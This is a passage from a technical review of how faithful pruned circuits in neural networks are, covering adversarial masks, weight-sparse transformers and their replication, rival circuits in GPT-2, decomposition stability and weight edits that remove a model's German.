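In the other case study, the prompt is `< u , v >`, and the full model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547 after "v". Pruning with an adversary keeps 158 parts. Attention in layers 1, 2 and 3 (counting from 0) carries information about the opening bracket forward to "v".

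Bushnaq and colleagues then removed the layer 1 attention outputs at "v". In the full model, the probability of the closing bracket fell from 0.547 to 0.015. In the pruned circuit under adversarial masks, it fell to 0.021. With the importance values as masks, it stayed at about 1.000, so a researcher relying on that result would conclude that the circuit did not depend on layer 1 attention.

Deleting one group of parts from the intact model is a simple experiment, and its result agrees with the adversarial score. It is stronger evidence than the princess result because it doesn't depend on an adversary finding strange combinations of masks. It also rules out differences in the penalty as the explanation, since both scores come from the same circuit.

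Pruning without an adversary leaves only 14 parts for this prompt. The penalties were much closer this time, 0.1 against 0.05, so the large gap in circuit size isn't specific to the princess settings. The small circuit predicts the correct bracket with its own masks but fails completely under adversarial ones. It does include two MLP parts that matter. Removing one from the full model lowers the correct bracket's probability to 0.158, removing the other lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. The model then favours other delimiters, such as a round bracket, so these parts seem to help determine which kind of bracket it closes.

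Removing parts from the full model can also give misleading results. In layer 3, removing all but one of the circuit's attention outputs lowers the probability only to 0.498. Removing the remaining output destroys the prediction, probably because that output keeps activations at their usual size. A part can therefore be necessary without doing anything specific to brackets.

### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

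To get small circuits, Gao and colleagues instead trained models that should be less tangled from the start. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The share they keep shrinks over the first half of training, and their sparsest models end up with about one nonzero weight in 1,000. They also keep only the largest quarter of the activations at many places in the model. These models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability.

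The models learn from Python code, and each of the 20 test tasks is a choice between two next tokens. One task is to choose between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. Another is to choose between one closing bracket and two to end a list. A third is to choose between `.add` and `+=` after a variable, depending on whether it holds a set or a string.

A node in these circuits is a neuron, an attention channel, or a single coordinate that a layer reads from or writes to. The learned mask covers these nodes, and pruning fixes each deleted node at its average value over the training text. Gao and colleagues look for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, or a typical probability of about 86% for the right token. They tune the pruning settings over 256 runs for each model and task. The pruned circuits are often badly over- or underconfident, so the researchers also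 fit a new scale and offset for the outputs, but they say it is unclear whether this is principled.

At the same task loss, circuits in the sparse models have about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in dense models of comparable ability. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

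The bracket circuit can be used to predict the model's behavior on new inputs, which is a much harder test than a task score. In the circuit, one attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a later head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. If this is right, an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make the model close a flat list with two brackets, and a very long nested list should dilute the average until the model closes it with only one. Both errors occur, and the dilution also affects the unpruned model and even dense models of similar ability, so the circuit captures something real about how the unpruned model works.

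However, getting such a clean circuit took some manual work. The researchers deleted parts that looked redundant and rescaled two activations to compensate, and they warn that this kind of rescaling can hide superposition. They checked one of the two rescalings by replacing a layer's contribution with a rescaled copy of an earlier layer's. This raised loss on ordinary text by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 when they deleted the contribution outright, so the contribution was mostly but not entirely redundant.

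### Sufficient, necessary and still incomplete

Gao and colleagues find that their circuits are both sufficient and necessary for the task. A circuit still does the task when every other node is fixed at its average value, and the full model does much worse when only the circuit's nodes are removed.

But a badly incomplete circuit can pass both checks. In the princess example, the six parts are sufficient, and removing one of them from the full model changes its answer to "his". Neither check shows whether other parts are also necessary, or whether the circuit's parts do the same job in the full model.

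Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fall short of *causal scrubbing*, a stricter test under which it should be safe to replace an irrelevant node's value with any other value it takes on the training text. In early experiments, that requirement alone was much harder to meet than mean ablation. They still think that mean ablation loses little, partly because they expect unnatural activations to harm performance much more often than they help.

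That is probably true of a randomly chosen mask. But pruning searches a huge number of masks for the few that give a low loss with few nodes, so it can find the unusual cases in which deletion helps. The main purpose of the replication that followed was to test whether this happens in practice.

### Drori's replication

In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (February 2026), Drori trained one dense and three weight-sparse transformers on simple children's stories. Each had two layers and between 0.5 and 1.4 million nonzero weights. The tasks were to choose "he" or "she" after a name, to choose "him" or "her" in a sentence with two people, and to end a sentence with a question mark or a full stop.

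Gao and colleagues' central result mostly held up. On both pronoun tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the three did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable. Drori then tested whether these circuits described the full model.

**A nonsense task.** He changed the "he" or "she" task so that the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Pruning still found a circuit with over 95% accuracy, using about 30 nodes, while the ordinary task needs about 10 for a similar loss. This is the tougher control suggested earlier. The model already represents the gender of names, but pruning connected that information to two arbitrary words. A 30-node circuit with an excellent score is therefore weak evidence that the model has a mechanism for the task.

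In the full model, one attention head focuses on the name when the model chooses between "he" and "she". The pruned circuit uses the same head but has none of the nodes that direct its attention, so the head attends equally to every word. The circuit still works because it keeps only value nodes that are active on names and nearly inactive elsewhere, which lets it skip the full model's step of finding the name.

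A node can play a different role in a pruned circuit than in the full model. In a pruned circuit for choosing between "him" and "her", one node's activation tracks the gender of the first person named. In the full model, the same node's activation at the end of the prompt doesn't depend on that person. A node in a punctuation circuit distinguishes questions from statements only after pruning. Labeling these nodes by their activations in the pruned circuit therefore gives the wrong labels for the full model.

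**New inputs.** The evidence for the failure on same-gender sentences, described at the start, comes from 100 pruning runs on one model, of which Drori kept the 77 with a loss below 0.15. Held-out opposite-gender sentences, 89% of which the full model gets right, would not have exposed the failure.

Pruning can amplify the signal from the remaining nodes because the models contain *layer normalisation*, which divides a list of activations by its overall size. Suppose ten nodes each add 0.5 towards "she" and the overall size is 10. After division, their combined signal is 5/10 = 0.5. A circuit with only two of the nodes adds 1, but if pruning has also shrunk the overall size to 1.25, the signal becomes 1/1.25 = 0.8, which is stronger than the signal from all ten. When Drori fixed the divisor at its value in the full model, he needed much larger circuits to reach the same loss.

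Fixing the divisor didn't reliably produce better circuits, though. On same-gender sentences, the circuits improved for a model of width 3,072 but got worse for one of width 1,024. Drori tuned the pruning settings once for each model and task and used them for all 100 runs, so this difference may be due to chance in the tuning.

He also listed the 20 nodes whose removal hurt the full model most and found that the circuits included few of them. He didn't treat this as strong evidence against the circuits, because the missing nodes were active almost everywhere and may only have kept other activations in their normal range. The layer 3 attention part in the bracket example seems similar.

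### What the replication leaves open

Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed, not that weight-sparse training is a bad idea. Unlike the original, his version replaced deleted nodes with zeros, because this usually gave smaller circuits. He later thought that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, though the one for choosing between "he" and "she" would have needed about 100 more nodes. His results therefore don't show how often the published circuits for Python code have the same faults. The successful predictions about brackets are evidence that at least one of those published circuits is less flawed than his.

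One commenter was surprised by the smaller circuits, having generally found that replacing deleted nodes with averages gave smaller circuits than replacing them with zeros. This commenter still thought the changes in what nodes and attention do were very clearly demonstrated. Another reported similar problems when pruning parameter decompositions, and argued that with so many nodes to delete, a mask can pick ones whose effects cancel in just the way needed for the right answer. This second commenter suggested using an adversary that switches deleted nodes back on, with one mask for a whole batch as in the last section, and thought this would also make it unnecessary to fix the divisors.

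A third commenter questioned Drori's appeal to masks on random networks. The commenter argued that even if you can find a usable screw by searching through enough oddly shaped pieces of metal, you can still learn something about a real screw's purpose from its shape. The commenter also thought Drori's example was just the lottery ticket hypothesis. Drori replied that the hypothesis concerns subnetworks that are trained further after being selected, unlike the random networks he had cited, and the commenter accepted the correction.

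The screw analogy is still a reasonable objection to relying on random networks alone, since they show only what a mask could do. The nonsense task is a better reply to that objection, because there masking produced a false mechanism from parts of a trained model.

### Single weights and pruned vision models

If the pruning algorithm is the problem, researchers can study sparse models without learning a mask. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed one MLP weight at a time and recorded where in a large body of text the predictions changed. They then had a language model write up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "inside a quotation", and kept the best one.

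They tested a rule by removing the weight only where the rule marked it as irrelevant, and then only where the rule marked it as important. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 10 units, removing it only where it is marked irrelevant raises the loss by 2, and removing it only where it is marked important raises the loss by 9. The rule then scores 1 − 2/10 = 0.8 on the first check and 9/10 = 0.9 on the second. A weight passed if its rule scored at least 0.75 on both checks and applied to no more than half of all positions. The table shows how many nonzero weights passed.

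| Model | On the text used to write the rule | On new text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

An earlier abstract of the work, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reported 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which matches the middle column. The strictest check roughly halves the sparse figures and cuts the dense ones by much more. This supports Drori's distinction between training and pruning, because sparse training seems to make weights easier to understand even without a task or a learned mask. Still, most nonzero weights have no reliable rule. The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it computes, and removing one weight at a time can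 miss weights that compensate for each other.

Zeros from pruning an ordinary model may not help in the same way. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights from trained image classifiers, retrained the classifiers to recover accuracy, and looked for the circuit behind each of 100 image classes. Two of the search's precautions addressed problems Drori had raised. The mask had to reproduce the model's own decisions instead of the correct labels, and deleting nodes couldn't reduce the divisor in layer normalisation below its value in the full model. Zhang then compared circuits from different models only at sizes where the circuits matched their own models equally well.

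Under these conditions, the pruned models' circuits were slightly larger than the dense model's. The dense model's circuits took up 15.0% of the nodes on average, and the pruned models' took up 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more. The pruned circuits contained about three or nine times fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the models.

Without the limit on rescaling, the pruned models' circuits would have looked better than they were relative to the dense model's. Zhang measured agreement between circuit and model on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing the limit lowered agreement from 0.78 to 0.63 for the dense model's circuits, but only from 0.74 to about 0.70 for circuits from the models with 90% of their weights removed.

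Zhang also tested the circuits on damage not caused by a mask. Removing 70% of the weights without retraining makes the model worse at many classes. Restoring only the removed weights inside a class's circuit undid 93% of the damage to that class, while restoring the same number elsewhere undid at most 42%. So these circuits contain much of what each class depends on. But they are not short explanations, because 15% of the nodes is about 11,000. Zhang also didn't test them against adversarial masks.

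These results don't contradict the smaller circuits that Gao and colleagues found. Zhang suggests that the difference arises because Gao and colleagues imposed sparsity during training, when a model can still reorganise its computation, but hasn't tested this by training the same image classifier with sparse weights from scratch. Sparsity can also come from rewriting a trained model's weights instead of deleting them. Zhang reports that Yan, Huang and colleagues split the weights of pretrained language models into sparse factors and found smaller circuits at matched fidelity (*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, 2026).

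### Would most published circuits fail?

Bushnaq and colleagues believe that unfaithful circuits are likely wherever researchers learn masks without an adversary, which they say covers a large fraction of the work on finding subnetworks. Their direct evidence comes from only a few prompts in one small model, where each prompt has its own mask and the loss rewards overshooting. Many published circuits use one mask for hundreds of prompts, and some methods match the full model's outputs or replace deleted parts with values from real inputs. These choices make it harder for an unfaithful circuit to get the right answer.

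But they don't make it impossible. The cancelling pair described earlier matches the full model exactly on every input. Drori found serious faults with a shared mask over ordinary nodes, and nearly half of the small MNIST circuits failed when their deleted parts took other realistic values. Most circuits found with a single mask would therefore probably fail a strong adversarial test.

The full decomposition also fails when the adversary searches for long enough, so that prediction is weaker evidence against the circuit than it may seem. How easily a circuit breaks, and on which inputs, matters more. It is a bad sign if a circuit breaks after four steps while another circuit for the same prompt keeps most of its score under the same attack. A failure may not matter much if it takes hundreds of steps to find and the mask that causes it has no effect on other prompts.

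Some uses don't require a complete circuit. A small circuit can serve as a smaller network for a narrow task, or it can suggest where to look. The six princess parts were useful for the second purpose because they correspond almost exactly to the two strongest pathways in the 150-part circuit. It would be accurate to describe them as one way to produce "her" from the model's parts.

Showing that a circuit can perform a task on its own is not enough when the conclusion depends on what the circuit leaves out. A safety researcher might want to show that a model's answer doesn't depend on some piece of information, or that deleting a mechanism won't affect other behaviour. The bracket example shows that a task score can be very poor evidence for such claims, since the score stayed at about 1.000 even though the circuit lacked a step that the full model relies on heavily.

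### An audit in nine steps

The cheaper checks come first here, because a circuit that fails them isn't worth attacking with an adversary.

1. Write down the claim, the inputs it covers and the largest acceptable error before pruning. If the claim is only that these parts can do the task, a good score on held-out prompts is enough. The remaining steps are for claims about what the full model does.
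2. Measure the full model on the same prompts, including the ones it gets wrong, and train the mask to match its output distribution instead of the correct answers.
3. Keep the divisors in layer normalisation at their values in the full model, and report the score before any refitting of the outputs.
4. Compare the circuit with the full model on held-out prompts. If the circuit scores higher, look for deleted parts that favour other answers and restore them.
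5. List the simpler rules that would also fit the pruning data, and write prompts on which those rules give different answers. If the two people in every pruning example have opposite genders, test sentences in which they have the same gender.
6. Prune for a nonsense task with the same kinds of parts, penalty and number of tuning runs. The circuit for the real task should be much smaller at the same loss.
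7. Compare each kept node's activations, and each head's attention, in the circuit and in the full model. Label the nodes by what they do in the full model.
8. Remove the same group of kept parts from the circuit and from the full model. The damage should be similar. Also try replacing the group with its average, because a part that only keeps activations at their usual size should then do little harm.
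9. Vary the masks on everything the circuit leaves out, beginning with random masks and ending with an adversary that has to use one mask for a whole batch of prompts. Report the error after several different numbers of search steps, try the worst mask on new prompts, and run the same attack on a circuit pruned with an adversary.

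## Checking stability, rival circuits and edits

Every step of that audit examines a single circuit. A circuit could do well on most of the steps even if a second search would find a different circuit that does equally well, and it would then be unclear which one explains the model. Researchers can search for such rivals. They can also retrain a decomposition to see whether the same parts reappear, or edit a part to see whether the model changes as the explanation predicts. None of the methods trains specifically to pass these checks.

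### Two circuits for one task

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* describes a search for rival circuits in GPT-2 small. A circuit counts as faithful if its accuracy on a task is at most ε below the full model's. Circuits for a task are *non-unique* if two different ones are both faithful, and *strongly non-unique* if those two also share only a small fraction of their combined edges.

The researchers used DiscoGP to learn a mask over edges, with zeros in place of the removed signals. After finding one circuit, R, they ran the search again with an extra loss:

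$$\mathcal L_{\text{overlap}}=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in R}\sigma(l_e)$$

Here |E| is the number of edges in the model and σ(l_e) is the probability that the new circuit keeps edge e. The new search can still reuse edges from R, but each one adds to the loss.

On IOI, the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John", this produced two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that both chose the right name every time but shared only 96 edges. The table shows this result and four others, along with the overlap between two circuits that differed only in their random seed.

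| Task | Accuracy of the two circuits | Overlap with the extra loss | Overlap with new seeds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 100%, 100% | 4.1% | 18.5% |
| "Herself" or "himself" | 96.0%, 95.3% | 6.2% | 21.0% |
| "Herself" or "themselves" | 98.0%, 91.3% | 5.3% | 21.1% |
| "These eyes" or "these eye" | 100%, 96.2% | 5.8% | 22.8% |
| Variable name in Python documentation | 98.9%, 100% | 11.0% | 21.3% |

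Four more grammar benchmarks gave similar results, with overlaps of 5.1% to 7.5% and accuracies of at least 92.6%. The same pattern appeared in a second language model, Pythia-160M.

The paper describes the 4.1% overlap as close to chance. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges by this count, so two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46, an overlap of 1.9%. The circuits shared twice as many, even though an extra loss penalized the second search for reusing edges. Without that loss, two IOI circuits of 897 and 971 edges shared 292, about 11 times as many as expected by chance. The searches clearly select some edges more often than others, but they can still find circuits without most of the edges they pick.

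### The edges that every search keeps

The researchers also ran the IOI search 20 times. With new seeds only, 20 edges appeared in every circuit, and with the overlap loss, 11 did. Each circuit keeps only about 3% of the model's edges, so 20 random circuits would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them. Eleven is therefore surprisingly many, and the model gets more than 90% of the prompts right with those 11 edges alone. The researchers nevertheless take the shrinking intersection as evidence that the circuits have no common core.

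Among those 11 edges, the researchers found three that reach 86.7% accuracy. These three form a chain from the input to the first MLP layer, then to the values that one late attention head copies, and then to the output. None of them carries the information that determines where the head attends, so the head probably attends about equally to every word.

Wang and colleagues found that this head, which is part of their hand-traced circuit, *lowers* the scores of names it attends to. If it attends equally to every word, it should lower "John" more than "Mary", because John appears twice in the prompt and Mary only once. The three edges may therefore just pick the name that appears less often. Prompts that mention both names twice would test this.

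Removing any one of the three edges from the full model leaves its accuracy above 99%, but removing any two lowers it to about 31%, well below chance. Removing one edge already breaks the chain, so the drop from removing a second must come through other connections to the same parts. The three-edge circuit is therefore a poor guide to why these edges matter in the full model.

When the researchers barred the search from using all three edges, it couldn't find a circuit with more than 80% accuracy on IOI. It could when they split the task by word order, so they conclude that even these edges are not essential. However, splitting the task makes it much easier. In one half, the answer is always the first name mentioned, and in the other it is always the second, so a circuit can use a name's position and ignore which name appears again.

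### Redundancy, or a test that is too weak

In statistics, something is *identifiable* if the available evidence allows only one answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues used small networks and simple tasks to study whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and that a single circuit could fit several algorithms. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* examines the same question in pretrained language models.

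Rival circuits can have two very different causes, one of which is a test that is too weak. Suppose three parts each add 1 to the log-odds of the right answer. The full model's log-odds are 3, which gives the right answer a probability of 95%. Any one part alone gives log-odds of 1, or 73%. If a circuit passes whenever the right answer comes out ahead, each part is a perfect circuit by itself, and the three circuits share no parts. But the model uses all three parts, and a test that compares the circuit's probability with the full model's would reject every circuit that leaves one out.

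In the redundant pair described earlier, with an output of min(1, a + b), the rival circuits come from the network itself, so no stricter test of the output will reduce them to one. The redundancy is harmless as long as the researcher presents A as one sufficient route and doesn't claim that the model depends on it.

Searching again with stricter tests, such as those in the last section's audit, can tell these cases apart. Rival circuits that pass are probably redundant, and any that fail were a product of the weaker test.

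*All Circuits Lead to Rome* includes one such comparison. With Edge Pruning, the researchers trained circuits either to give the right answer or to match GPT-2's distribution over its whole vocabulary. They report the lowest overlap between any two runs:

| Task | Trained on the right answer | Trained on the whole distribution |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.4% | 34.0% |
| Variable name in Python documentation | 10.9% | 34.4% |

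They attribute the increase to matching the whole distribution, which forces circuits to keep edges unrelated to the task. That may explain some of the increase, but we would also expect one if the weaker loss had accepted false rivals. Even with the stricter loss, two IOI circuits can share only about a third of their combined edges.

The two IOI circuits in the first table don't look like a simple redundant pair. When the researchers removed the smaller circuit from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, although 1,193 of the larger circuit's 1,289 edges remained. One explanation is that the larger circuit needs the 96 shared edges, which is plausible because losing just two of the three core edges breaks the task. The other is that the larger circuit works only when the rest of the model is off, in which case it would fail the any-combination test. Removing the smaller circuit but keeping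 the shared edges would help decide between these explanations.

Redundancy may also explain why ACDC's results depend on the order in which it examines attention heads. Given the redundant pair, ACDC deletes whichever part it tries first and then has to keep the other. When the researchers changed only the order of heads within each layer, the resulting IOI circuits had 353 edges on average, of which 174 appeared in every run. EAP has no such ordering, but its circuits changed when the researchers replaced the names in the prompts, even though changing the names should not affect how the model does the task.

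### Does counting guarantee rivals?

The paper also has a theorem intended to explain why rival circuits exist. It assumes that each edge adds a roughly fixed amount to the model's scores on each prompt, then compares the number of possible circuits with the number of distinguishable results.

For example, there are about 848 million ways to choose 10 edges from 40. If we round a circuit's score on each prompt to one of 100 values, four prompts allow only 100 million combinations of scores, so some circuits must have the same scores on all four. Five prompts allow 10 billion combinations, so every circuit could have a different one.

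The theorem uses a coarser description of the model than the experiments do, with only 156 edges for GPT-2 small. At the same resolution, 24 prompts would allow more combinations of scores than there are circuits of all sizes combined, so the argument doesn't guarantee rival circuits on an ordinary test set, though it doesn't rule them out. The argument also shows only that two circuits agree with each other, while the theorem assumes that they agree with the full model. The experiments are much better evidence than the proof that circuits aren't unique.

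### Does a decomposition change with its capacity?

Feature splitting makes an explanation depend on how many parts the researcher allows. A transcoder with 4,000 features might use one for the names of months, while a transcoder with 32,000 might use a separate one for each month. Both could reproduce the model's output, but they would describe its computation differently.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by training VPD with half, one, two and four times the 38,912 subcomponents of their main run. They counted a subcomponent as alive if it activated at least once per million tokens. Each run had 6,500 to 7,000 live subcomponents and about the same accuracy and sparsity. When they increased the size of transcoders from 4,000 features to 32,000, the number of features in use rose almost in proportion. A separate geometric comparison confirmed that the larger transcoders were splitting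 features rather than learning new ones.

VPD discourages feature splitting because its masks can turn the other narrow pieces back on, which makes the output too large and points it in the wrong direction. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have seen no feature splitting in any model they have decomposed with VPD or their 2025 method. The 2025 experiment described earlier, in which a strong penalty broke a single block into about 100 parts, may be an exception.

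Even the smallest run in the capacity test had room for 19,456 subcomponents, nearly three times as many as it used. The test therefore shows that VPD leaves spare capacity unused, but not what happens when capacity runs short. It also doesn't measure the effect of the penalties, which Bushnaq and colleagues describe as more sensitive and which can change the number of subcomponents.

They recommend starting the decomposition of a new model with too many subcomponents and plotting each one's average importance on a logarithmic scale. The plot usually drops sharply between live and dead subcomponents, which shows how many are needed. Training works best with no more than about twice that number.

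### Comparing two runs part by part

A constant number of parts doesn't mean that they are the same parts. To check that, a researcher has to train the decomposition again from a different random seed and match the subcomponents. If one subcomponent reads from v and writes to u, and another reads from v′ and writes to u′, the cosine similarity of their weights is

$$\cos(uv^{\top},\,u'v'^{\top})=\cos(u,u')\,\cos(v,v').$$

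If both pairs of directions have a similarity of 0.9, the subcomponents have a similarity of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Reversing both directions of a subcomponent doesn't change its weights, so the product correctly stays the same.

Two runs can match poorly even when neither has failed, because they can divide the weight differently between subcomponents that every input uses. Comparing the sums of those subcomponents would show whether the runs still give the same account of what the matrix does.

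A good match between runs doesn't prove that the parts are right, either. If the training data or the loss favours a wrong explanation, every run may find it. For instance, many of Drori's circuits independently learned to choose a pronoun from the second name alone. The three edges in the core of the IOI circuits, which every search kept, may be similar. If they just select the name that appears less often, the agreement between searches shows only that this shortcut is easy to find.

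### Grouping the rank-one parts

A mechanism can need several subcomponents, often in different weight matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents after training by searching for the groups that give the shortest description of which subcomponents are important together. They rarely used the groups in their own analysis, because most subcomponents were interpretable individually, and they didn't tune the setting that controls group size. Their method compares importance only at the same position in a text, so it can miss a mechanism whose parts act at different positions, such as an attention head that reads information at one position and uses it at another.

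In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner tested ten ways of measuring which subcomponents belong together. He used 20 published decompositions of small networks, for which he could work out the correct groups from the weights. He gave each method the correct number of groups and scored its results on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

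| How the method measures similarity | Average score |
|---|---|
| Importance values rise and fall together | 0.992 |
| Importance is above 0.1 on the same inputs | 0.976 |
| Importance is above 0.01 on the same inputs | 0.761 |
| Gradients, combined with incoming activations (K-FAC) | 0.248 |
| Effects of small weight changes on the output (Fisher) | −0.012 |

Mayner had predicted that the Fisher method would do better, but the results strongly favour grouping by importance. However, the groups can be sensitive to the threshold, since lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 made them noticeably worse. The networks were probably also an easy case, because each mechanism handles one input feature, so its parts are needed at the same times. On 27 artificial decompositions built with known groups, grouping by importance did no better than chance, while the Fisher method scored 0.36.

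Mayner then tried several of the methods on the 67-million-weight language model. No one knows its correct groups, so he measured how much the model's predictions changed when he kept only some of the groups. Grouping by importance again did best. For the prompt "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", turning on the selected groups restored 99.9% of the log-probability of "her" that the model lost with all groups off. The selected groups from two gradient-based methods restored almost none.

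Removing the importance-based groups also disturbed unrelated text more. These groups may have contained more of the model, which would make them look more necessary for the chosen prompts. All these comparisons used a single decomposition of the language model, so they don't show whether another training run would produce the same groups. A researcher could test this by matching subcomponents across two runs and scoring the agreement between their groupings in the same way.

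### An edit as a prediction

An explanation of a part should predict the effect of changing that part. In the emoticon edit described at the start, Bushnaq and colleagues made one subcomponent push the model towards "o". If that subcomponent acts only on the first character of an emoticon, the rest of the model's output should stay the same.

They measured side effects as the KL divergence from the original model, both on the 20 tokens either side of each emoticon and on text where the subcomponent was unimportant. For comparison, they fine-tuned the model with LoRA, a standard method that adds trained low-rank matrices to the weights, to produce "o" in the same places and leave the surrounding tokens alone.

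| LoRA training examples | Side effects near emoticons | Side effects elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Less than the manual edit | More than the manual edit |
| 947 | Less than the manual edit | Less than the manual edit |

With enough examples, ordinary fine-tuning worked better than editing the subcomponent. But the manual edit needed no new training examples and did less damage to general text than a LoRA trained on ten examples. Bushnaq and colleagues think a better choice of writing direction could reduce the side effects, because their edit also affects the layer between the subcomponent and the output.

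The edit tests only half of the explanation. The researchers overwrote the subcomponent's original writing direction, so the result depends on where the subcomponent acts and hardly at all on what it originally did there. They also measured success only at tokens where the subcomponent was active, so emoticons it misses didn't count against the edit. Five other subcomponents in the same matrix also respond to emoticons.

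### Removing German with one number

An August 2026 experiment on the same decomposition left the reading and writing directions alone and trained only the strength of selected subcomponents. For a subcomponent with weights uvᵀ, the edited matrix is

$$W'=W+(m-1)\,uv^{\top}.$$

Setting m = 1 leaves the subcomponent unchanged, m = 0 removes it, and a negative m reverses its contribution. The goal was to destroy the model's ability to predict German while preserving its ability to predict English.

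The researcher first edited 16 subcomponents that seemed related to German. This damaged German predictions and spared English, but it often ruined French, Spanish and Italian too. Most of the 16 had automatic labels about foreign languages in general, and only one label mentioned German alone. Training only that subcomponent's strength made German predictions about as bad as a uniform guess and raised the cross-entropy on English by less than 0.1. This took about four German training tokens, compared with 32 for LoRA.

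The comparison favors the edit, as the researcher acknowledges, because the decomposition had already been trained on text that included German. The edit's effect on other languages is more informative. By mistake, the training objective protected only English, yet the single-number edit barely affected French and Spanish. LoRA damaged both, even when the researcher confined it to the weight matrix that contains the German subcomponent, so the location of the edit can't explain the difference.

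The model's Italian still got worse after the edit, although the label didn't mention Italian. The researcher checked and found that the subcomponent also responded to Italian, so the label was wrong.

The best version of the edit reversed the subcomponent, which VPD's masks can't do because they never go below zero. So even a perfect score under those masks wouldn't guarantee that the edit leaves the model's English intact. The edit did leave it intact, which is extra evidence that the subcomponent has little to do with English.

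The researcher chose the single subcomponent after seeing the damage done by all 16, and made no comparison with sparse autoencoders. In a stronger test, the researcher would choose the subcomponent and predict the effects of changing it in advance, including effects on related languages, then compare the results with those of equally large changes to other subcomponents in the same matrix. Even then, success would mainly show where the subcomponent matters, as with Christensen and Smith's edits to facts about athletes.
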